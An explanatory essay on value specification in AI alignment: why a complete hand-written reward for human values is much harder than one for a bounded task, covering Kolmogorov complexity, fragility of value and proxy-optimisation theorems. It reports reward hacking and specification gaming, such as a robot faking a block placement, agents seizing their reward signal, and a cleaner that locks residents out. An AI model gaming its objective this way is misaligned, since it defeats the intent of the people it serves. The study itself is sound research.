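# Why a hand-written reward for all human values is harder to produce than one for a small task

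## What is being asked for when someone asks for a reward that captures human values

In AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, value specification is the problem of stating an objective that ranks outcomes as people would. The objective assigns a number to a description of a possible outcome, and the AI system acts to raise that number. Programmers often write such objectives for small tasks, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that nobody can write one for everything humanity values.

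### Rewards, utilities and proxies

Suppose a company sells a robot that cleans flats. Its programmers can't put "keep the place nice" into code, so they write a rule that counts the dirty patches in the camera image once a minute and subtracts one point for each. This rule is a reward function. It gives a number to what an AI system does or brings about, and training or planning then tries to raise that number. During training, the robot tries many movements, and the learning algorithm makes those that led to higher scores more likely.

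The people who live in the flat care about more than dirt. They prefer a clean floor with the vase intact to a clean floor with the vase broken. A utility function records such preferences by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The philosopher Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes it as an exact score for every possible set of circumstances. When an action's result is uncertain, a system that follows a utility function multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose the residents give 10 to a spotless floor with the vase intact, 2 to a spotless floor with the vase broken, and 9.5 to a floor with a few crumbs and the vase intact. A fast sweep that leaves no crumbs but has a one in ten chance of breaking the vase is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. A slow sweep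 that leaves a few crumbs and never touches the vase is worth 9.5, so the robot should go slowly. Under the dirt rule, the fast sweep scores higher, because the rule deducts points for crumbs but not for a broken vase.

The count of dirty patches is therefore a proxy, an objective the system actually pursues in place of the one its designers meant. A proxy can go wrong by leaving something out, like the vase, or because the score depends on what the machine senses while the designers care about how things are. A robot with tape over its lens detects no dirt and loses no points. Petersen gives the example of an AI that earns reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and learns to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded,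 notes that reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise reward, may seize control of their own reward signal. It treats such cases as separate from its main subject, a future design whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs. The difficulty with that design is deciding what the function should contain.

A bad proxy does more damage when the system has more optimisation power, which is how far it can push the world towards the outcomes its objective scores highest. Suppose three cleaning robots run the same line of code, which rewards them for having less dirt in the camera image. The first can only roll and mop, so it mops, and the rule works well enough. The second can also lift the corner of a rug, so it could hide dirt there, which is quicker than mopping. The third can operate the front door, so it could lock the residents out because they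 bring in mud.

### Writing an objective down and fitting one to data

A hand-written reward is one that people state directly in code or formulas. For the code to run, every term must be defined, ultimately in operations the machine can perform. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has happiness as a basic term. Defining it as the enjoyment of human potential, or a similar philosophical phrase, replaces one undefined phrase with another, and the programmer still has to reduce it to mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom concludes that coding a complete representation of human goals looks "hopelessly out of reach" (quoted in Petersen).

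Petersen points out that even goals much simpler than happiness are hard to specify. An order to make as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap on first use. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it doesn't settle this, because someone must still say which similarities matter (shape, history, the dust on the surface). Human values are thus one of many goals that are hard to spell out. Any claim that they are especially hard has to be about how much is left open and what happens when a machine fills the gaps badly.

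The alternative is to fit the objective to data about people. The robot company could show residents ten thousand photographs of rooms, ask them to rate each one, and train a model to predict the ratings. The predicted rating then serves as the reward, so nobody has to specify what makes a room pleasant. MIRI's technical agenda, quoted at length in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), compares this with image recognition, where a programmer could hardly write a rule that picks out cats but can build a system that learns to recognize them from examples.

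A fitted objective is still a proxy. A comment on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on Arbital, where Yudkowsky and others set out problems in alignment, recounts a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to produce whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. The commenter believed that the team fixed this by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints. The story is second-hand and the repair sounds easy, but the objective failed even though nobody had written it by hand, much as the dirt rule fails when there is tape over the lens.

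### Two assignments

Bostrom classifies advanced AI systems partly by how much they leave to their users. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his book, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. A genie is also called a task AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that a bounded amount of effort and resources must be enough to complete each order, and that the result must not keep improving as the system puts in more. "Fetch my coat" meets this condition, but "make people happier" doesn't, because people could always be made happier still.

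A sovereign in this sense need not be powerful. The reading guide says that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as one if it acted on its own judgement. Bostrom also thought that the difference between genies and sovereigns was small, and that each could more or less emulate the other. The useful difference is in what the AI is assigned to do, such as "put a strawberry on this plate" or "do what is best by humanity's values with everything you can reach".

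For the comparison to be fair, the same very capable system has to receive both orders. A present-day robot arm that moves fruit raises little of the problem because it can do little else. The strawberry order involves one kind of object and one place, and the job eventually ends. The order to do what is best has no place, deadline or point of completion, and its only standard is aggregate human values, a single ranking of outcomes meant to represent what all people value, taken together. Even small orders leave a lot unspecified, however. In Arbital's example, an AI told to "just paint all cars pink" might paint everything in sight to make sure it covers anything that could be a car.

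### The argument in five premises

The case against writing down a reward for all human values runs as follows.

1. What people value has many parts, and no short rule generates them.
2. A strong optimiser sacrifices whatever its objective omits or gets wrong.
3. People differ in what they value, so a single function for everyone requires contestable choices about how to combine them.
4. A function with the whole universe as its scope has to score situations about which nobody has settled judgements.
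5. A bounded task avoids most of this, because it touches few of the things people value and comes to an end.

The complexity of human values and the strength of an optimiser cause trouble only in combination. If a machine can only mop a floor, it hardly matters that its objective omits almost everything people value, and a machine of any power would be safe if one line of code could state everything people value. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) combines the two in a thought experiment. A man in a wheelchair has a device that makes any outcome he can specify more likely, and his mother is inside a burning building. He tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the request. He wanted her alive, unburned and preferably not traumatised, and he would have liked the family dog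 to survive too, but not if saving it meant losing her. Each clause he might add to the wish would rule out one bad outcome and leave the others possible.

Disagreement between people and the scope of the task raise a different difficulty. Even a team with unlimited time and the ability to translate English perfectly into code would still have to decide what to write. It would have to choose whose ranking to use where two people's rankings conflict, and what number to assign to a kind of future that no one has ever considered. Unsettled questions arise even in small cases. In discussing the rescue of one woman from a fire, Yudkowsky encounters the questions of whether a frozen head is a person and how much a chimpanzee is worth.

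People disagree about how much easier a bounded task would be. On Arbital's estimate, building a task AI instead of a sovereign might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied to Yudkowsky in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. According to a summary of that reply, Pope thinks that getting an AI to duplicate a strawberry is not all that hard in principle, but that developers would have to start with an AI that has more general goals and then modify it. If he is right, the small task may be easy to state but still an odd place to start.

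The premises allow that a correct function could exist in principle. Yudkowsky grants that a human brain is finite, so some finite message would describe every judgement its owner would make, but he points out that this message need not be short. The premises also allow that a machine could understand what people value. In May 2024 he added a note at the top of the essay to reject the opposite reading, explaining that the essay is about how much would have to go into an AI for it to want the right things, not about what it could predict.

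### Where the argument came from and what it applies to

Yudkowsky and MIRI developed these ideas from the 2000s onwards, largely in online essays. Much of the early writing replied to people who believed they had found the one rule that would make an AI behave well. *Value is Complex and Fragile* (2012) describes a "cottage industry" of proposals for a single simple principle and predicts that none will work. Bostrom's 2014 book restated the problem in academic form and gave it the terms "genie" and "sovereign".

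Interest at MIRI and related organisations then moved towards task AI, which is how the two assignments came to be considered together. Arbital reports that Yudkowsky advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, because that is more likely to produce a complete list of problems, and then to see which of those problems a limited task makes easier. He feared that people who began with limited tasks would cross problems off the list too early.

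People outside MIRI criticized the argument early on. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky view AI systems as "reward-maximizers". This objection mainly challenges the second premise. If advanced systems do not work by maximizing a score, leaving something out of the score matters much less, whoever wrote the score.

The debate has since changed because developers now seldom write the whole objective of a general-purpose system by hand. They first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on a mixture of rewards, much of which is not hand-written. These rewards include scores from models fitted to people's preferences between answers, grades that another AI gives using written guidelines, and automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests.

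Barnett concluded in 2023 that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI must learn them, and has little bearing on whether alignment is hard. His evidence was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which he thought could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, in answers that anyone can read and check. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. He argued that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to get a usable statement of human values, and that this now looked easier than MIRI had suggested.

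Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, that a sovereign's full set of values is "not just non-hand-codable" but also impossible to teach on a first attempt, because those values are too strange and complicated. He and Barnett therefore agree that nobody will write the function by hand, but they disagree about how much of the old difficulty remains once a trained model can supply the judgements. Good answers to ethical questions support Barnett's position. They are weaker evidence about a machine that uses those judgements as its objective, because it would search for the outcomes that score highest, including any that do so by mistake.

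## How much a description of human values would have to contain

The first premise, usually called complexity of value, is that no short rule generates what people value. Much of the argument depends on the technical meaning of "short", which comes from computer science.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million-digit string that repeats 01 has low complexity because a single line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is just as long but almost certainly has no pattern that a program could use to shorten it, so a program that prints it must contain practically the whole record.

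This length depends on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most the length of an interpreter that runs programs from one language in the other. That interpreter can still be long. If some language had "good life" as a built-in command, a program for a good life would take one line, but the interpreter would have to define what a good life is. "Be nice" seems like a short instruction because the person who hears it already has most of what it takes to interpret it.

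A string can also look random when a short program can compute it, as with the first million digits of pi. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so a long search for a short description can fail even though one exists. Repeated failures to write a short program that captures what people value therefore wouldn't prove the thesis, though a single success would refute it.

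A utility function can be a program, so it too has a shortest version. Arbital's *Complexity of value* applies the measure to an AI that has no further chance to look at humans once its builders finish it. For such an AI to do acceptably well, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data.

### Why intelligence does not supply the goal

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is that a capable system can have almost any goal. A machine could understand physics better than any human and use that understanding only to make paperclips. If the thesis is true, making a machine more intelligent doesn't by itself give it good values, so somebody has to put them in.

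The orthogonality thesis leaves open how much work it takes to give a machine good values. Arbital compares a machine with good values to one that maximises the amount of diamond. Diamond is carbon with its atoms in a particular arrangement, so a fairly short description can specify it. If a description of everything worth having were only slightly longer, paperclip maximisers would still be possible, but a careful team could easily avoid building one. Complexity of value is the further claim that the description is much longer. This claim assumes orthogonality, because a machine that became good simply by becoming intelligent would need no description.

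Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that orthogonality applies to large language models, since they absorb human knowledge and human preferences from the same texts. This claim is about how one kind of system gets its preferences, and it doesn't show that other combinations of ability and goal are impossible. He also considers human values complex and mostly implicit, so he largely agrees with Yudkowsky on premise 1.

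### Frankena's list

People value money for what it buys, and they value some of what it buys for its own sake. Philosophers call the latter kind of value intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces one of the most comprehensive lists of intrinsic goods, by the philosopher William Frankena. Grouped by subject, it contains:

- life, health, strength, activity and consciousness
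- pleasure, satisfaction, happiness and contentment
- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom
- beauty and the experience of it
- good character, love, friendship and cooperation
- a just distribution of good and bad things
- freedom, self-expression, power, achievement and a well-proportioned life
- peace and security, but also adventure and novelty
- reputation, honour and esteem

Almost any philosopher who has written on the question will find their answer on this list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The list is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it pools the answers of rival theories and would be just as long if one theory were correct and the rest mistaken. The list may also be too short, since it has no explicit entry for wilderness or animal species, which some people value for their own sake.

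The whole list of values fits on an index card, so the number of entries is only a small part of the difficulty. A programmer would have to define each entry in a way that separates the forms people value from those they don't. For example, a screen of changing random dots always shows something new, but hardly anyone who wants novelty wants that. A man in a padded cell is secure in a sense, but few people want that kind of security. Arbital claims that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python code.

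Showing that some entries are only means to others would shorten the list. Freedom, for instance, might matter only because free people are happier. Suppose a machine's only goal is to raise one woman's happiness, which is 6 out of 10. If the machine can only change the rules at her workplace, it gives her more say over her hours, and her happiness rises to 7. The machine promotes freedom without having been built to value it. If it can also operate on her brain, it can set her happiness to 10 and keep it there, whether or not she ever makes another choice.

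Arbital draws a general test from cases like this. Freedom reduces to happiness only if increasing freedom produces more happiness than any other method would, and for a powerful machine it almost certainly doesn't. Showing that more freedom sometimes produces more happiness isn't enough. Anyone who thinks the woman was better off at 7 therefore values something besides happiness, though that something may not be freedom, since the operation also takes away her work and her friendships.

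### Explaining worthwhile happiness to a machine

Arbital also gives an example about happiness alone, in which somebody tries to explain to an AI which happiness is worthwhile. It calls the example very bad but says it may still give the right intuition.

The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The programmer has to explain that a high number in a computer's memory isn't happiness, and that somebody must feel it. The AI then suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. Somebody now feels the pleasure but has nothing in their life to be pleased about, so the programmer has to add that worthwhile happiness comes from what a person does and experiences.

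Next the AI suggests a human in a holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that can simulate any surroundings. The person has adventures and friends, but the friends are projections. The programmer replies that it matters to believe what is true, and that apparent relationships should be real. The AI then asks what makes a human relationship good to be happy about. An answer would have to cover friends who stay out of fear and friends who are paid to be there, among other cases.

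Each correction adds a fact that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones. The AI could know that happiness requires a human brain without knowing whether the cause of the pleasure matters. Once told that pleasure should come from experiences, it would still need to be told whether those experiences must be real.

A critic could propose one rule for all the cases, such as "happiness that the person would still approve of after learning exactly what caused it". For many people, this would exclude the wire, the holodeck and the paid friend. But the rule is short because it relies on the person's own judgement, so a machine applying it would need to consult a person or an accurate model of one.

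### The counting argument

These examples show particular short rules failing, but someone could always propose another. Arbital therefore gives a general reason to expect short rules to fail: most strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. (The figure is only an illustration.) A byte is 8 bits, so the specification is one of 2^8000 possible strings of 8,000 bits. A description of 990 bytes or less has at most 7,920 bits. There is one string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on, so the number of available descriptions is

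1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^7920 = 2^7921 − 1.

Each description produces at most one string, so fewer than 2^7921 of the 2^8000 thousand-byte strings can have a description of 990 bytes or less. Even a saving of ten bytes is possible for fewer than one string in 2^79, or about one in 6 × 10^23. Fewer than one in 2^7919 can have a description of ten bytes or less, which is closer to what believers in a single principle hope for.

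The arithmetic is correct, but it gives every string equal weight, as if human values had been picked by tossing a coin 8,000 times. Most things people want to describe didn't arise that way. Ordinary software can compress a novel to less than half its size. A table of the planets' positions over several centuries would fill many volumes, but nearly all of it can be reproduced from Newton's laws and a set of starting positions. The count doesn't show whether human values can be compressed like the planetary table or are closer to a random string.

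Anyone who proposes a short rule for human values has to explain why what people value should be regular enough for the rule to fit. A short rule can describe how the planets move because the same force acts on all of them. The obvious candidate for a similar explanation of values is natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants, but the use of contraception shows that selection didn't give people one overriding desire for descendants.

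According to Heylighen, evolution produced many "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Such mechanisms make mistakes, and evolution corrected them by adding more mechanisms, each dealing with a different part of the problem and a different timescale. On his account, their results are never combined into a single score. This is better evidence for the complexity of human values than the counting argument, because it concerns how those values came about.

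### Genes, upbringing and the brain

Genes and upbringing also limit how long the description could be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to record, and the whole genome takes about 775 megabytes, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in 146 million words, or less than a gigabyte of text. Sights and sounds would add far more, though few of their details can make much difference to what a person values.

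If the genome's capacity, about 775 million bytes, limits the length of a description of human values, the description might fit on an ordinary phone. It would still be hard to write by hand. Even if only a thousandth of that capacity went into values, the description would run to 775,000 bytes, roughly a 300-page book. A programmer also could not copy it from the genome, because genes contribute to a person's values through a body, a childhood and a society. A machine would have to reproduce that whole process to derive the values from the genes.

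Arbital considers an extreme version of this idea. A very small program might, in principle, simulate evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turned out like humanity. Since Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, human values might then count as simple. Arbital excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would do terrible things to the minds they simulated. It therefore claims only that nobody has a reliable, practical and acceptable way to write an AI's goals down briefly and still get enough of what is valuable, not that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity.

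Research on human choice suggests that people would struggle to write the description even if they had the space. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and those who didn't gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had picked looked solemn. The experiment shows that people have poor access to their own preferences, but not that those preferences are complex, since a simple preference can also be hidden.

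The same paper's more direct evidence about complexity comes from neuroscience. The brain uses at least two processes to value things, one that repeats actions that brought reward before and one that predicts the results of an action. The values they produce keep changing and depend on reference points, such as whether a person thinks they already own an object. But the paper also suggests that the second process might contain a fairly consistent utility function, which habit obscures. If so, some of the apparent complexity comes from mechanisms that people wouldn't consider part of their values.

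Heylighen goes further than Arbital, arguing that a complete utility function is impossible. He starts with the example of a shopper, who may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability, the effort of getting the product and whether the seller deserves support, and who will think of more criteria with more time. Even with a fixed list of 24, somebody would have to score each product on every criterion and decide how much each one counts. If the criteria also affect one another, there are 276 pairs to consider, as well as groups of three or more.

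His other argument is that there are too many possible outcomes for any computer to evaluate them all. A chess game offers about 30 moves at each of some 60 turns, which makes around 4 × 10^88 sequences, and the real world offers far more. But the rule for scoring those outcomes could still be short, since the definition of checkmate takes a few lines and applies to every one of those games. The shopping example is better evidence that human values are complex, because its scoring rule keeps growing.

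### The comparison with factual reasoning

Scientific knowledge is enormous, but a few principles seem to underlie much of the reasoning that produces it. One is Occam's razor, which gives simpler explanations more initial trust. Another is Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory that then shifts belief towards whichever explanations best predicted the evidence. Arbital points out that natural selection shaped human reasoning on problems such as finding fruit trees and working out who was plotting against whom. The resulting ability was general enough for people to discover general relativity.

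The thesis is that human values have no simple core. An AI that learned to behave well in three kinds of situation might then behave badly in a fourth, because the fourth involves something people care about that the first three did not. Arbital adds that programmers should be suspicious of an AI that gives correct moral answers it had no way to learn, because it has more likely learned what makes them trust it than discovered a simple basis for all morality.

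One reason for the difference is that factual mistakes cause failures that help correct them. A hunter who misjudges where the deer went comes home without food, and a rocket built on bad physics misses its target. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can be right about every fact and still get no feedback that moves its goal towards human values.

Moral thinking generalises to some extent, however. People who once cared only about their own group have come to care about strangers, and many now care about animals, often because somebody pointed out that the same reasons applied. Heylighen cites Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, roughly that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. He also reports that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. The contrast is therefore less sharp than Arbital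 suggests. But a principle of impartiality mostly settles whose interests count. It leaves open what those interests are, which is the subject of most of Frankena's list.

### Theories with a single principle

The most direct challenge to premise 1 comes from philosophers who think only one thing is good. Hedonists think that thing is pleasure. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, describes their view as one of the oldest and simplest theories of value, going back to about 600 BCE in India. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick defended it. If they were right, most of the items on Frankena's list are ways to get pleasure, and the correct utility function might be quite short.

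Even someone who valued only pleasure would have to define it for a machine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* considers two definitions. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that small regions of the brain add to a sensation. A machine that maximised pleasure in this sense could alter people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt as good as anything can. If pleasure instead means any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and turn each one's signal up to the maximum. Both outcomes fit the instruction "maximise pleasure", so the instruction doesn't fully describe the goal.

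Other single principles also fail in the paper's examples. A machine whose only goal was to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one whose only goal was to satisfy human desires could rewire people to have desires that are easy to satisfy.

A committed hedonist may accept the trillions of tiny minds, provided they really feel pleasure. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that no one who considered the matter clearly could agree with the hedonist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared a world that contained only pleasure with one that had slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities, and he found it absurd to prefer the world with only pleasure. Most philosophers who have written about intrinsic value have also rejected hedonism.

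If the function is meant to represent what people value, their horror at a world of tiny contented minds is direct evidence that they value something else. A hedonist can reply that the horror is a prejudice if the function is meant to represent what is truly good. Arbital concedes that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling what makes a value judgement correct. It mentions reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two are consistent.

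Reflection might also make values simpler. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* asks whether a person who could choose their own preferences would still want regular doses of ice cream. Perhaps people would discard many such wants as accidents of evolution and culture. They seem less likely to discard friendship, variety and truth until a single principle remained, but this is a guess, because nobody has carried out the reflection.

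A commenter on Arbital's page thinks the length of the description matters less than whether people are sure enough to commit to it permanently. He thinks that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamond, they wouldn't be ready to build a particular definition of diamond permanently into a machine. If he is right, a hedonist shouldn't hand-code pleasure either, however short the correct formula is.

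### Short instructions that refer to people

The thesis rules out a short description of the goal itself, but not a short instruction that tells a machine where to find the goal, so Arbital limits its claim to "non-meta" solutions. A comment on the page explains the term by giving examples of meta solutions. An AI might learn from cases that people have labelled and ask whenever the labels leave something unclear, or it might model the mind of the person who gives an order and do what that person meant. Another example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree.

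In computer science, the conditional complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it from some other input. A telephone directory is long, but "copy the book on the desk" is a short instruction for anyone who has the book. Similarly, human values could be very complex on their own but much simpler for a machine that can study people, because human brains already hold most of the data.

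An instruction to do "what people want" would still have to specify which of their habits and opinions count, since people regret some habits and would change some opinions if they knew more. Arbital reports that nobody yet knows a simple rule that would take observations of humans and return their true values, or even a good target for a task AI.

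## What strong optimisation does to an objective with something missing or wrong

The second premise is that a reward covering nearly all the parts of what people value would still lead to a large loss. It is closely tied to the fragility of value, the thesis that strongly optimising a slightly wrong statement of human values yields a future with little or no value. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claimed that the future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it came, reliably and in detail, from human morals and from the standards people use to revise them.

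### A mind that never gets bored

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except the wish to avoid repetition. It would find the best experience it could create and repeat it until its energy ran out, because it would have no reason to create the second best.

According to *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009), the future would lose most of its expected value if it lacked any one of boredom, sympathy or consciousness. Boredom is also hard to specify. According to a summary of the essay that MinibearRex (2013) posted in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, people want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, but not with breathing or thinking. Changing the shade of the pixels shouldn't make it count as a new game.

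People want variety even after they have found the best option. Any competent machine also explores, because something it hasn't tried may be better than anything it has, but that reason weakens as the machine learns more and disappears once it is sure it has found the best option.

A better reply is that human values overlap. An endless loop would score low on an objective that still included knowledge and achievement, both on Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, because nobody in the loop learns or finishes anything. To score well, the machine would have to satisfy those terms in some empty way, perhaps by repeating one moment of discovery and wiping the memory each time. The harm from a single omission therefore depends partly on what the rest of the objective rules out.

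### A worked case with two goods

A small calculation shows how leaving something out of an objective causes harm. Suppose people care about how pleasant and how varied life is, and both draw on the same 100 units of resources. Let *a* be the units used for pleasantness and *b* the units used for variety, so *a* + *b* is at most 100. Let the true value be ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each extra unit used for either one adds less value than the one before.

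The world starts at (30, 30), with 40 units unused. The programmers forgot variety, so the machine's objective is simply *a*.

| *a* | *b* | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 6.80 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 7.65 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 2.30 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 99.999 | −2.30 |

At first the machine uses the idle resources, which raises the true value from 6.80 to 7.65, close to the 7.82 at the best point, (50, 50). Once the idle units run out, the machine can only raise *a* by taking from *b*. At (90, 10), people are as well off as they were at the start, because 90 × 10 = 30 × 30. After that they are worse off, and the true value falls towards minus infinity as *b* approaches zero.

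The machine's objective does not penalise variety, but moving from (99, 1) to (99.9, 0.1) raises its score by 0.9. For people, the extra pleasantness adds less than 0.01 and the lost variety subtracts 2.30, a loss the objective does not include.

The damage in the table comes both from leaving out *b* and from people needing some of each good. If people valued *a* + *b* instead, the machine would finish at (100, 0), which would be worth 100, the same as any other division of the resources, so leaving out *b* would do no harm.

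Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), gives the example of a university department that counts publications. At first the count encourages researchers to do more research. But because their time is limited, they eventually send journals many versions of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

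### When an omission is bound to do harm

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalised this pattern as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In Neth's account of their model, a state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as the amount of happiness or beauty. Each feature has a minimum value. A cost function represents limited resources, and a state is feasible only if its cost is no more than zero. The true utility depends on all *n* features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. All three functions are continuous and increase with each feature they depend on.

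Their first result is that if the machine's steps converge on a feasible state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the machine has reached that score while an omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the score unchanged and frees some resources. The machine can use them to increase a feature that does count, which raises the score and contradicts the assumption that it was already the highest.

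This result doesn't yet show that people end up worse off. To show that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition they call compactness. For any level of true utility, the states that are worth at least that much and that the cost function allows, ignoring the floors, must form a closed and bounded set. This means nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without losing value or running out of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if and only if, for every proxy that omits a feature and every level of utility, however low, there is an omitted feature whose floor could be set low enough for optimisation to push true utility to that level or below.

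Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. In his example, true utility is *x* + *y*, both features have a lower limit of zero, and feasible states satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32. A machine that maximises only *x* goes to about (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. People lose if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but gain slightly if it started at (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases. The theorem concerns what would happen if the lower limits were low enough, and here the limit of zero stops the decline.

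Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, and a machine can do great harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If nothing can be worse than −10, then the states worth at least −11 include every state the cost function allows. That set is unbounded once the floors are ignored, so it isn't compact.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had never switched the machine on.

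The case of pleasantness and variety shows the difference. Suppose a law of nature kept variety from falling below a floor. Minimal Balance would hold for any floor under 50, since the best point has 50 units of variety, but Actual Balance would hold only for a floor under 10. With a floor of 20, the machine would stop at (80, 20), worth 7.38, and people would be better off than they were at (30, 30) even though the objective omits variety.

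Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires that no gain in the measured features could make up for losing the omitted one. Still, many people believe this about freedom or friendship, and they should expect a strong optimiser to make things worse if its objective leaves those out. The results also don't show how fast this happens, as Neth points out. They describe where optimisation ends, but not how long the good period lasts.

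### An error that is small everywhere

The machine above had an objective that left out half of what mattered. An objective can also include everything that matters but score it slightly wrongly. If the error is small in every possible state, the damage is small too, however powerful the machine is.

Let *u* be the true utility and *p* the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than *e*. Let *s* be the state with the highest true utility and *t* the state with the highest proxy score, which is the one the machine brings about. Then:

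1. *u*(*t*) ≥ *p*(*t*) − *e*, because the two functions differ by at most *e* at *t*.
2. *p*(*t*) ≥ *p*(*s*), because *t* has the highest proxy score.
3. *p*(*s*) ≥ *u*(*s*) − *e*, because the two functions also differ by at most *e* at *s*.

Together these give *u*(*t*) ≥ *u*(*s*) − 2*e*, so the machine's outcome is at most 2*e* worse than the best one. If the error is at most 0.1, a machine dividing the 100 units would reach a true value of at least 7.62, compared with a best possible value of 7.82.

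If the proxy's error can be as large as *e*, no bound on the loss smaller than 2*e* can be guaranteed. Suppose the best state is worth 1 and another is worth 1 − 2*e*. If the proxy scores the first state *e* too low and the second *e* too high, both score 1 − *e*, and the machine may pick the worse one.

The bound contradicts the simplest version of fragility, on which any error is fatal. It doesn't depend on the strength of the optimiser, so it would apply equally to a superintelligence and a weak machine with this objective. But it requires the error to be small in every state the machine could bring about, including states nobody has seen or imagined. Programmers can check an objective only against cases they think of, and a powerful machine may bring about very different states because it searches for the highest score wherever that is.

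### An error in a few states

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a weaker guarantee. In its model, developers can make sure that the machine's value function agrees with the human one in nearly all states, but they can't limit the size of the error in the rest.

One way to model an optimiser is to start with a probability for each state of the world and shift probability towards the states the optimiser scores highly. As the optimiser's power grows without limit, almost all the probability ends up on states at or near the highest score. One example multiplies the starting probability of a state with score *g* by e^(*kg*), where *k* is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

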